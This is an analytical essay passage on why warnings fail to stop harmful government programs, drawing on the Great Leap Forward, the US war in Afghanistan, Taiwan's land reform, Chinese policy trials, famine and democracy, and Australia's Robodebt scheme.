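On July 14 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter. Peng began by praising the achievements of 1958. He then wrote that the steel campaign had wasted labor and materials, that inflated harvest figures had made people think the food problem was solved, and that "petit-bourgeois fanaticism" had led the party into errors. He suggested that the party study these errors, generally without blaming individuals.

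Mao had the letter copied for the other leaders and answered it in a speech on July 23. In the version printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he played down the shortages, saying that vegetables, soap and hair-grips had been short "for a time" and that he saw no reason for people to be tense. He also complained that his critics had sat through one conference after another with "not a murmur" and had spoken only after things went wrong. He was partly right, but after the purge of 1957 few people would have expected to criticize him safely.

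A CIA study describes Lushan as the first open challenge to Mao's leadership since 1935. Mao treated it as a plot. Peng had recently visited the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly criticized the communes that same month. Peng and his supporters lost their posts, and the party then attacked more than three million officials and members as "right opportunists". Local leaders who had been closing canteens and lowering their targets now had strong reason to reopen the canteens and raise the targets. That autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than in any other year of the famine.

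Peng's letter passes two of the tests more easily than Zhu's objection does, because Mao read it himself and most of the people who would die in the famine were still alive at the time. It is weaker on specifics because it dealt with waste, imbalance and exaggeration and did not forecast mass starvation, although Time credits Peng's group with warning of a looming famine.

In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, told a conference of 7,000 officials that many details in Peng Dehuai's letter had been accurate. He still defended Peng's dismissal on the ground that Peng had led a faction with foreign connections, so the leadership continued to punish Peng for the letter even after this admission.

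### Afghanistan, where people could speak

American officials' public optimism about the mission in Afghanistan lasted for most of twenty years. Fear on the scale seen in China can't explain this, because no American official risked being sent to a labor camp for doubting the mission.

SIGAR asked former senior officials when they had begun to doubt. William Wood, the ambassador from 2007 to 2009, recalled sensing even in his early days that "we were kidding ourselves". Michael McKinley, ambassador from 2014 to 2016, said he and others had discussed a collapse of the Afghan government five years before it happened, though theirs was a minority opinion. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought very few people by 2012 believed the United States could defeat the insurgency and leave the government fully in control.

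People reported these memories after the collapse, when it was easy to remember having doubts. The 760 interviews behind SIGAR's August 2021 lessons report are better evidence, because its staff had collected them over the preceding years. The Washington Post sued for access to many of them and published them in 2019 as the "Afghanistan Papers". In them, officials privately admitted failures while the government spoke publicly of progress.

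In November 2009, while President Barack Obama was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, his ambassador in Kabul, Karl Eikenberry, cabled Washington to argue against it. He wrote that President Hamid Karzai was not an adequate partner, and that a larger American force would make the Afghans more dependent and delay the day when they could take over. Obama sent 30,000 more troops. That December, Eikenberry publicly told Congress that he supported the plan he had just opposed in private. He may have been persuaded, since Obama had also set a date for starting to bring troops home.

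SIGAR's most specific warning was about "ghosts", soldiers and police whom corrupt Afghan officers invented to collect their pay. Its auditors had raised the problem well before 2021. In July of that year President Joe Biden still cited an Afghan force of 300,000, and his Pentagon spokesman repeated the figure six days before Kabul fell. On August 14, when the Taliban held most of the country, the payroll system listed 112,924 police and showed 93.5 percent of them as present for duty. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, later estimated that the army and police together had really numbered 40,000 to 50,000 at best.

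Officials now regret some other errors that no one seems to have warned them about. Several told SIGAR that the United States doomed the project in 2001 by leaving the Taliban out of the Bonn conference, which chose Afghanistan's new government. But Malkasian observed that the omission "seems to have struck no one as odd". Neumann pointed out that the war looked won at the time, and that few people would have seen a reason to negotiate with an army that had dissolved.

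The doubters also disagreed about what to do. Some blamed the invasion of Iraq for diverting troops and attention, while others thought more American effort would only have done more harm. Some would have kept a small force in Afghanistan indefinitely, an idea McKinley rejected. A president who took them all seriously would have learned that the program was failing, but not whether to expand it, shrink it or leave.

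### Why objections do not travel

Punishment is the simplest reason warnings went unheeded. The zoologists spoke in 1956, while the party was inviting open debate, and the discussion ended once the party began punishing people who had accepted the invitation.

Career incentives can have a similar effect without any purge. After 2009 the US military described money as a "weapons system" in Afghanistan and often judged commanders by how much of their emergency fund they had spent. An officer who reported that a project was useless was also reporting that he had wasted his budget. In ProPublica's *What the US Didn't Learn in Afghanistan*, the analyst Anthony Cordesman says that nobody wanted to "preside over a very visible American defeat", and that a group of true believers was also in denial. Officials on short postings were safer describing slow progress and leaving the result to their successors.

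*Private Truths, Public Lies* (Kuran, 1995) uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where people go beyond keeping quiet and publicly support what they privately oppose. Peng seems to have done this after Lushan. In a September 1959 letter, printed as an appendix in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he thanked Mao for his patience and called his own "bourgeois world outlook" deep-rooted. In 1962 he wrote a far longer letter rejecting the main charges against him, so he had probably not believed the confession.

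False support also keeps doubters from learning how many others agree with them. Suppose ten officials at a meeting all think a plan will fail. One will say so whatever the others do. Another will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the tenth. The first objection prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose a recent purge has made the boldest official slightly more cautious, so that he too waits for one other person to speak first. Nobody speaks, even though all ten still think the plan will fail and the other nine are as willing to speak as before.

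When people are too afraid to object, their leader can't tell their silence from agreement. Mao took his colleagues' silence at the earlier conferences as a sign that they had accepted his decisions.

Other objections reach decision-makers, but nobody has to act on them. SIGAR issued nearly 900 reports and other products and made almost 1,500 recommendations. It could claim large savings on individual contracts, but it could not make a president or Congress decide whether the whole effort still made sense. Officials could also stop collecting an unwelcome figure, as the American-led command in Kabul did in 2018 when it stopped assessing how many districts each side controlled.

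Even requiring officials to answer warnings may change little. The US State Department has a "dissent channel" through which its staff can send objections to the secretary of state and receive an answer. In July 2021 about two dozen people at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left, and to ask for faster evacuations. The department replied. Kabul fell a month later, before the withdrawal was complete, and many of the people they had wanted to evacuate were still there.

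### Good reforms had critics too

People also warned against reforms that worked. A government that stopped whenever someone predicted disaster would never have built a railway or given workers the vote, so these failures don't show that leaders should simply listen to critics.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied such warnings in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He looked at two centuries of opposition to equal civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state, and found the same three arguments each time.

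Three arguments against reform are perversity, futility and jeopardy. The perversity argument is that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect. Critics of poor relief in England, for example, said it would create more paupers. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing important. The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto thought that a small elite would go on ruling no matter who could vote. The jeopardy argument is that a reform will destroy something valuable that people already have. In the 1860s the British politician Robert Lowe opposed giving the vote to working men because he thought it would endanger good government and liberty, but both survived after Britain extended the vote.

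Some party conservatives made similar criticisms of China's recovery after 1978, comparing the new special economic zones, where foreign companies could invest, to the enclaves that foreign powers had forced on the Qing. The zones later became some of the richest places in the country.

Hirschman did not claim that the three arguments are always wrong, and several correct warnings in these cases fit his scheme. Zhu's warning was a perversity argument, because he expected a campaign to save grain to lose it instead. So was Eikenberry's fear that more troops would make the Afghans more dependent. Chris Mason, a former political officer in Afghanistan, made a futility argument when he called the attempt to build a "Jeffersonian democracy" there far-fetched. Hirschman also found that reformers have stock arguments of their own, such as the claim that doing nothing would be even more dangerous,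 or that history is on their side. His categories can help readers recognize a familiar argument, but not judge whether it is true in a particular case.

### How much a warning should count

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs end in disaster, and that critics warned against 90 percent of the disasters but also against half of the other programs. Critics would then have warned against 540 programs, of which 90 ended in disaster.

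| | Someone warned | Nobody warned |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in disaster | 90 | 10 |
| Did not | 450 | 450 |

Critics warned against 540 programs, and 90 of them ended in disaster. Those 90 made up nine-tenths of all the disasters, but a warning raised the estimated risk only from 10 percent to about 17 percent. The absence of a warning was more informative, since only 10 of the 460 programs without one, about 2 percent, ended in disaster.

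The absence of warnings is reassuring only if critics can speak without being punished. Suppose fear silences so many of them that only 10 percent of disastrous programs, and 5 percent of the others, draw open criticism. A program that someone warns against then has an 18 percent risk of disaster, almost the same as before. But if nobody objects, the risk is still 9.5 percent, hardly lower than if the leader had never asked for objections.

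A warning is stronger evidence of trouble if critics rarely give that kind of warning about sound plans. In the first example, warnings came before 90 percent of disasters and 50 percent of other programs, so they were 1.8 times as common before disasters. Suppose that detailed warnings, with a named cause and evidence for it, come before 60 percent of disasters and only 5 percent of other programs, which makes them 12 times as common before disasters. Then 60 of the 100 disasters and 45 of the 900 other programs would have had such a warning, so a program that received one would have a 57 percent chance of ending in disaster.

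Real warnings don't come with these percentages, but some of their features are easy to check, such as whether the critic has described something that should happen before the main harm. If Zhu was right, insects would multiply before the harvest failed, and officials could have watched for them. They couldn't do the same with a warning that a reform will corrupt the nation, because it doesn't describe any early sign.

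The critic's record also matters. The Qing officials who resisted railways objected to foreign methods in general, and the exiles who kept predicting the collapse of the Soviet economy had been wrong before. Their next objection might still be correct, but it would be weak evidence of a flaw in the particular plan. An objection is more informative when it comes from someone who shares the program's aims and has supported other parts of it. Peng, for example, had served the party for three decades and praised the Great Leap before he criticized it.

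Several critics provide stronger evidence than one only if they reached their conclusions separately. In the first example, two independent warnings would raise the estimated risk to about 26 percent. Ten scientists who had all heard the same story about a Prussian king would provide little more evidence than one of them.

Critics who have something to lose by speaking deserve a hearing because they are probably sincere. But their courage doesn't show that they are right, since many people have risked their careers for bad ideas.

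A 17 percent risk would not justify cancelling most reforms, but it would often justify a small study. Zhu had asked for one when he called for more research. It was feasible, because Zheng, who had supported the killing, began examining sparrows' stomach contents to learn what they ate. He published his first results in 1957, the year before the mass killing began.

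## Trials, reversibility and opposition: what lets a program correct itself

To correct itself, a program needs both information and officials who act on it in time. The research on sparrows that Zhu Xi requested could have saved harvests only if officials had acted on the results while enough sparrows were still alive.

In a policy experiment, a government tries a policy in some places before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere, which can reveal a failure while it is small. A policy is reversible if the government can undo it without causing more hardship or expense than people can bear. Opposition is effective when people the government doesn't control, such as voters, judges, journalists or rival politicians, can force it to change course.

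A program can have trials, reversibility or opposition without having the other two. Tanzania's Ruvuma villages were a successful trial of voluntary cooperation, but the ruling party banned their association. Mao could cancel the sparrow campaign with an instruction, but that did not bring back the birds. Lenin retreated to the New Economic Policy after opposition had taken the very destructive form of strikes and armed revolts.

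Reversibility can decide whether a reform is worth trying. Suppose a reform is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. The average result is a loss of 5 if the government can't undo the reform, but a gain of 3 if it can stop after 4 units of harm.

### Popper's case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for correctable reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian" social engineering, which starts from a blueprint for a whole society, with "piecemeal" engineering, which repairs one institution at a time. His argument has five main premises:

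1. Nobody knows enough to predict the effects of remaking a whole society.
2. If a government changes many things at once, it can't tell which change caused which result.
3. Mistakes in small reforms do less damage and are easier to correct.
4. Carrying out a blueprint takes concentrated power over many years, and rulers with that power tend to silence the complaints that would reveal their mistakes.
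5. People can agree on which existing evils are worst more easily than on what an ideal society would be like.

Popper concluded that governments should attack the most urgent evils one by one and watch what happens.

The history of these programs supports the premise about ignorance, but ignorance is also a problem in small reforms. The sparrow campaign was a single measure against one pest, but it was dangerous because the whole country adopted it before anyone had checked the results. Popper's third premise therefore holds for reforms that reach few people or are easy to undo, but not for every reform that changes only one thing.

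The premise about tangled causes is also well supported. Economists still disagree about what caused the Great Leap famine. They have made progress mainly where policies differed from county to county, which is the kind of variation a deliberate trial creates.

The link between large reforms and silenced critics is weaker. Britain launched its National Health Service nationwide on July 5, 1948. The elected government that created it lost power three years later, and the opposition party that replaced it kept the service. Popper counted health insurance as piecemeal reform, and he never limited piecemeal reform to small problems. But if a new health system for nearly 50 million people is piecemeal, his distinction depends less on the size of a reform than on whether voters can remove the reformers.

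The least reliable premise is that people agree about evils. Although people rarely defend hunger, they do defend the arrangements that contribute to it. A landlord and a tenant, for example, are unlikely to agree that high rents are the most urgent evil in their village.

### Reforms that can't wait

Some reforms work only as a whole. Sweden, for example, could not have tried its 1967 switch to right-hand driving in just part of Stockholm first. Other reforms are possible only while a political opportunity lasts, because a slow trial gives opponents time to organize. Meiji Japan's rapid reforms are one example. Land reform after the Second World War is a better test because economists have measured its effects.

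Within about ten years of 1945, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan transferred large amounts of farmland from landlords to tenants. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) describes the Japanese and Taiwanese reforms as a strategy against the spread of communism. Taiwan offered an unusual opportunity for reform. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had just lost mainland China, partly because they had lost the peasants' support, and few of them had ties to Taiwanese landowners. They had also crushed an uprising in 1947, killed thousands of people and imposed martial law. *Taiwan's Exaggerated Land Reform, and the Related Ideological Struggle* (Huang, 2015) puts more weight on luck. Chen Cheng, who had long favored land reform, happened to be governing the island as the mainland fell and could overcome resistance in his own party.

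*Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) describes three phases of the reform. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the annual yield. In 1951, after a small trial sale in 1948, it began selling public land, most of which had belonged to Japanese owners, especially sugar companies. In 1953 it began breaking up private holdings larger than about 3 hectares of average rice land and selling the excess to the tenants who farmed it. In the median township, the share of farm households that owned all the land they farmed rose from 32 to 64 percent by 1961.

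Over the same years rice yields rose by more than 40 percent, and for decades scholars gave the land reform much of the credit. To test this, Kim and Wang needed differences in the extent of reform between townships that were unrelated to how promising their farms were. For the public land, they used the share of each township's land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For the private land, they compared townships where a lot of land was in holdings just above the 3-hectare limit to townships where more was in holdings just below it.

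Kim and Wang found that the sales of public land raised yields by about 6 percent in the average township, or at most a sixth of the total increase. Farmers who no longer had to grow cane for the sugar company could plant a second crop of rice. The famous breakup of private estates had no detectable effect on yields, but it shrank the median farm in the average township from about 0.5 hectares to 0.2. At 1961 yields, a farm that size would produce 480 kilograms of rice a year, too little to feed one adult. Many women left these farms for factory work. Kim and Wang think fertilizer and better rice varieties, paid for largely with American aid, probably did more to increase the harvest.

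These results weaken the claim that land reform had to happen all at once. Taiwan did it in stages, and the stage that raised yields mostly involved land the state already controlled, so it had the least need to move quickly against landlords. A trial of the 1953 law in a few townships might have shown that the new farms were too small. But it would also have alerted landlords elsewhere, who could then have evicted tenants or divided their land among relatives.

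The government also deliberately made the reform hard to undo. It barred most new owners from selling for ten years and sent inspectors to make sure the old estates did not re-form. Taiwan also had no effective opposition, yet the reform caused no disaster. One likely reason is that families kept farming much the same fields, so a mistake about ownership did not stop anyone from growing food.

Kim and Wang compare townships, so they can't measure benefits that reached the whole island, such as political stability. The thesis *Land Reform and Structural Transformation* reaches a more favorable conclusion about long-run effects in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. But all three grew fast, so studying them together risks the selection problem Geddes described.

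### "From point to surface"

China's Communists had tried out policies place by place since the 1940s, when they lacked the staff to carry out land reform everywhere at once. They called this going "from point to surface". The method did not prevent the Great Leap, partly because the "points" of the 1950s were usually models that leaders had already decided to copy. After 1978 the trials became more open-ended. Villages that let families farm their own plots again were an early success, and the practice spread nationwide between 1980 and 1982.

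The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls the later system "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials propose and adapt policies, while senior leaders set the goals, protect the experiments they like, stop others and decide which to spread. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann, 2009) argues that this suited a government that did not know what kind of economy its reforms would produce, and so could not work out the best order of steps toward it.

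China's state-owned companies were the hardest case, because closing a bankrupt factory could also end its workers' housing, health care and pensions. Officials understood by the mid-1980s that they would have to reform companies, banks and welfare together, but their early attempts stalled. According to the Tokyo Foundation, work on a bankruptcy law began in 1983, and the law that eventually resulted dates from 2007. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) accepts that the long series of trials could be judged wasteful, since inefficient companies kept their privileges throughout. But on its account, the trials also gave officials years of practical experience, which they could use when outside shocks such as the Asian financial crisis of 1997 made large reforms possible.

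According to Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), the method helped most where political elites could profit from new businesses. It largely failed to provide social goods, which needed both citizens who could supervise officials and strict enforcement from above.

### Why the trials looked too good

For *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry published guidelines and chose provinces, which then chose cities or counties. If the results looked good, the ministry extended the trial in waves and then made the policy national. About 46 percent of the policies never became national. Officials usually stopped expanding these instead of openly canceling them.

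That failure rate is evidence that the trials did some filtering. But in 81 percent of the experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than the places left out, even though the planning agency's rules called for representative sites. Ministers favored provinces where they had once worked, and ambitious local leaders volunteered because a successful trial improved their chances of promotion. Trials were less likely in places with recent unrest, so they tended to leave out the people most likely to object.

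Local governments also spent about 5 percent more on the policy area under trial, but not when the policy went national. A hypothetical country with 20 rich counties and 80 poor ones shows how the two biases combine. A policy there costs 3 percent of income everywhere, and raises incomes by 6 percent in rich counties and 1 percent in poor ones. The trial takes place in 8 rich counties and 2 poor ones, and eager officials in those ten counties spend enough extra to raise incomes by another percentage point.

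| | Rich counties | Poor counties | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 8 counties, 7% each | 2 counties, 2% each | 6% |
| Whole country | 20 counties, 6% each | 80 counties, 1% each | 2% |

The trial suggests a net gain of 3 percent of income, but the national policy produces a net loss of 1 percent. Weighting the poor counties properly would lower the trial's estimate from 6 percent to 3, but that is still too high because the extra spending affected every trial site.

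Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully correct for such things. When a trial county's income from land sales doubled because of interest rates and terrain rather than the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. They estimate that policies' effects on local growth were 74 percent smaller after national adoption than in the trials. Some of that drop would occur even with perfectly chosen sites, because a government that adopts the policies with the best results will adopt some that were merely lucky. The study also doesn't compare these trials with having no trials, which might have been much worse.

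In one case, a longer trial prevented the mistake. From 2003 the government let some counties bypass the city governments above them and deal directly with their provinces. The trial began mostly with richer counties, which benefited, and later included many poorer ones, which did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have roughly canceled out nationally. The trial ended in 2015 and the policy never became national.

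Since 2013 China's central government has left less room for local variation. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) used 3.7 million documents up to 2020 and found that local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Compliance replaced innovation as a way for officials to improve their chances of promotion. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing wanted them. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* offers a different reading, in which trials have become obligatory but not necessarily less common. An official who is ordered to experiment may have even more reason to report success.

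### Plans that kept coming back

China's planners kept making grand plans after the Great Leap. In *Bringing the Economy to Life*, Barry Naughton describes a Ten-Year Plan for 1976–85 that relied on imported factories, paid for with oil exports. Between July 1977 and the summer of 1978, leaders raised the proposed imports from $6.5 billion to $80 billion, but China ended 1978 with $167 million in foreign reserves. The plan assumed that oil output would reach 250 million tons in 1985, but it reached half that.

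The plan collapsed at the end of 1978, and because most of the planned factories had not yet been built, leaders could use the money this freed to ease grain quotas and import food. By the mid-1990s the government had abandoned four plans in a row about halfway through, although some had been too cautious rather than too ambitious. Growth for 1991–95 was planned at 34 percent in total, but the economy grew by 76 percent. Planners had not become much better at prediction, but their errors did less harm once farmers and companies could ignore the plan.

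### Famine and the free press

Trials and reversibility help a government that wants to correct itself. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that elections and a free press can give it a reason to do so. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy.

He observes that a famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of the population. Its victims often starve because they have lost the income to buy food, even where food is available. A government can therefore prevent most famines fairly cheaply, for example by offering paid work on roads and dams. Rulers don't go hungry themselves, so they may not bother. But if they face elections and an opposition, they could lose their jobs for letting people starve, and they learn about hunger from newspapers before it becomes a famine.

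India is Sen's main evidence. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government's public works employed nearly five million people at their peak. China's leaders in 1959 did not have to fear critical newspapers or an election.

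Whether the disputed cases count against Sen depends partly on definitions. Olivier Rubin's *Democracy and Famine* (2011) examines food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that even the Maharashtra drought caused tens of thousands of extra deaths. If any of these was a famine, Sen's claim is false as he worded it. A defender can reply that the democracy was not really functioning, but if the famine itself is the evidence for that, the claim becomes true by definition. A weaker claim, that elected governments avoid famines that kill millions, is consistent with all four cases.

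Sudan is a harder case for Sen's argument. In 1988, under an elected government, perhaps a quarter of a million people starved in the south, where the government was fighting a civil war. Britain also had elections and a lively press in the 1840s, when about a million people died in the Irish famine, but few people in Ireland could vote. Elections seem to protect people when the government needs their votes or the support of their allies, and the victims of both famines had too few votes and allies.

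Sen and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out a more uncomfortable limit in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). In the mid-1980s, India's death rate was about 12 per thousand and China's about 7. India had 781 million people, so about 3.9 million more died each year than would have died at China's rate. Every eight years, these extra deaths exceeded the toll of the Chinese famine, which the estimate they used put at nearly 30 million.

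Mao's government had spread basic health care and schooling through the countryside. China's life expectancy had reached 68 by 1982, as Fortier and Wen (2016) note in *The Visible Hand*, while India's was about 55. Drèze and Sen explained that a famine makes news and embarrasses ministers because it is sudden and easy to photograph. A child's death from diarrhea in a village without a clinic does neither. India's opposition parties could have campaigned on such deaths but mostly didn't.

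The Indian state of Kerala had both elections and clinics, and it achieved a life expectancy close to China's despite being poor, so India did not have to choose between them. Democracy is not necessary for preventing famine, since one-party Tanzania imported food when its harvests failed. But in India, elections and newspapers made one kind of failure, famine, very damaging for politicians.

### Wider swings under autocracy

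The Chinese Communist Party governed China during both the worst famine of the twentieth century and one of the fastest economic expansions on record. If autocracies typically produce such a wide range of results, they are riskier than democracies even when the average results are the same.

Growth figures partly support this. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance*, found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and that it also varied more over time within autocracies. Poor countries tend to have unstable economies and undemocratic governments, so poverty could explain part of the pattern. Mobarak (2005), in *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development*, tried to separate the effects of poverty and democracy and still found that democracy made growth steadier.

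To test whether leaders affect economic growth, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth tended to change, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, but not detectably after a democratic leader died. This is what one would expect if legislatures, courts and elections limit how much one person's judgment matters. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, are more skeptical about individual leaders, because growth is so erratic that few leaders' effects can be distinguished from chance.

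Autocracies' growth figures are also less trustworthy. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with satellite measurements of night-time brightness and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent. This could bias the comparison in either direction, because exaggerating good years makes growth look more variable and hiding bad years makes it look steadier.

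## What automated government has already done

In the 2010s, the governments of Australia and the Netherlands used software to recover overpaid benefits and wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people who had claimed them. This happened even though both countries have elections, independent courts and a free press. The harm was far smaller than in the state-building programs because neither government was trying to remake a society, but both made some of the same errors.

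The software was also simpler than people often assume. Australia's system applied a fixed rule based on division and used no AI. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model that learned from past cases, but only to choose which applications its staff would check. Generative AI, which writes text in response to instructions, came into wide government use only later.

### How Robodebt invented debts

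"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it in detail. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

Australian benefits for students and job seekers depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office, however, knew only what employers reported for a whole year or period of employment. In Scott's terms, annual earnings were legible to the government and fortnightly earnings were not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how officials filled the gap:

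1. Take the income that employers had reported to the tax office.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights in the period.
3. Compare the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, ask the person to explain.
5. If the person could not disprove it, demand repayment.

In an invented example, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200.

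| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | $100 |

The student declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging makes it look as if the government overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,200. Officials often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the total to $5,720.

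Deanna Amato switched from full-time to casual work when she began studying, and later received a student benefit for six fortnights. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), averaging her income overstated it almost fourfold for those fortnights and produced a debt of $3,215.38. The organization's earlier statement (2019) gives the debt as $2,754. Both put the true overpayment at $1.48. The government's letters had gone to an address she had left years before, so she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund.

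For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files and asked employers for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, the government sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find evidence of their earnings. Some of those earnings were five years old, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

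The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

In a 2015 trial, only about 40 percent of the people contacted responded, which suggested that most debts would be based on averaging alone. Officials expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the trial. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

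### Why the warnings did not stop it

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the law would have to change. One of the ministers, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, agreed that officials should work on the change.

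By March, the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new law was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. The officials who knew about the legal advice therefore missed its warning, but most of the Cabinet never had the chance to consider it.

Newspapers began reporting false debts in December 2016, soon after the letters went out in large numbers. That month, the country's main welfare organization wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced wrong figures. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new internal opinion in favor of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, it gave him a false reason why the 2014 opinion no longer applied. In April 2017 he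 reported that the system's debts were accurate based on the information available. For the next two years, ministers cited his report as proof that the system was lawful.

People could also challenge a debt before a tribunal. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful.

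The department applied each ruling only to the person who brought the case and kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed, and in May 2018 one official advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so people with the same problem could not cite them. The Federal Court later concluded, in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing to get a final answer.

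In August 2018 a law firm hired by Social Services sent a draft opinion saying that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finish it.

The scheme ended because two people sued. Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of $3,725.04 in February 2019. Officials cut it to $602.87 within a week, later cut it to zero, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. They could have done the same to anyone who went to court. But Victoria Legal Aid also brought Amato's case, and in September the government's most senior legal adviser confirmed that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. In November the government stopped using it that way and conceded Amato's case.

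### What follow-up has found since

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. An account published by Kate Chaney MP (2026) says it had wrongly pursued at least 450,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

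In June 2026 a judge approved a further robodebt settlement that included $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to pay the compensation before the end of 2026.

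Investigators disagree about how much the officials knew. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped or had become lawful without new legislation. In March 2026, after questioning more than 40 witnesses, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had deliberately misled Social Services in 2015 and another had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. But it accepted that some officials honestly saw no difference in principle between the new scheme and the old practice of averaging as a last resort.

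The anti-corruption commission also cleared Morrison. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio that year, ministers were meeting for four to six hours at a time, and his department had certified that no new law was needed. This is a reasonable defense of Morrison, but it also means Cabinet approval offered little protection. If ministers can't check what their departments tell them, a false statement in a summary may be enough to start a national program. The commission blamed a rushed timetable and officials' ignorance of benefits law, and thought independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead as it did.

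A separate inquiry, applying a lower standard than corruption, found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*). They included two former heads of Human Services, one of whom the anti-corruption commission later cleared.

A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that involve important points of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou would like to think that the old tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017 if it had operated under the same rules.

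Other reforms have been slower. In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear way to seek review. The government accepted this, at least in principle, but in July 2026 it was still promising to develop one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). An independent member of parliament introduced her own bill in September, and the attorney-general's office replied that consultations were continuing.

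Another automated system penalizes people who fail to meet the conditions for their benefits. The government began suspending some of its harshest penalties because of software errors and failures to follow the law. More than two years later, on October 20, Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the penalties would resume the following week. The department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

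### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A harsh rule for recovering payments probably did more of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal than the algorithm people often blame. The Dutch tax authority pays parents the benefit in advance and checks their entitlement later. For years it held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs were entitled to nothing.

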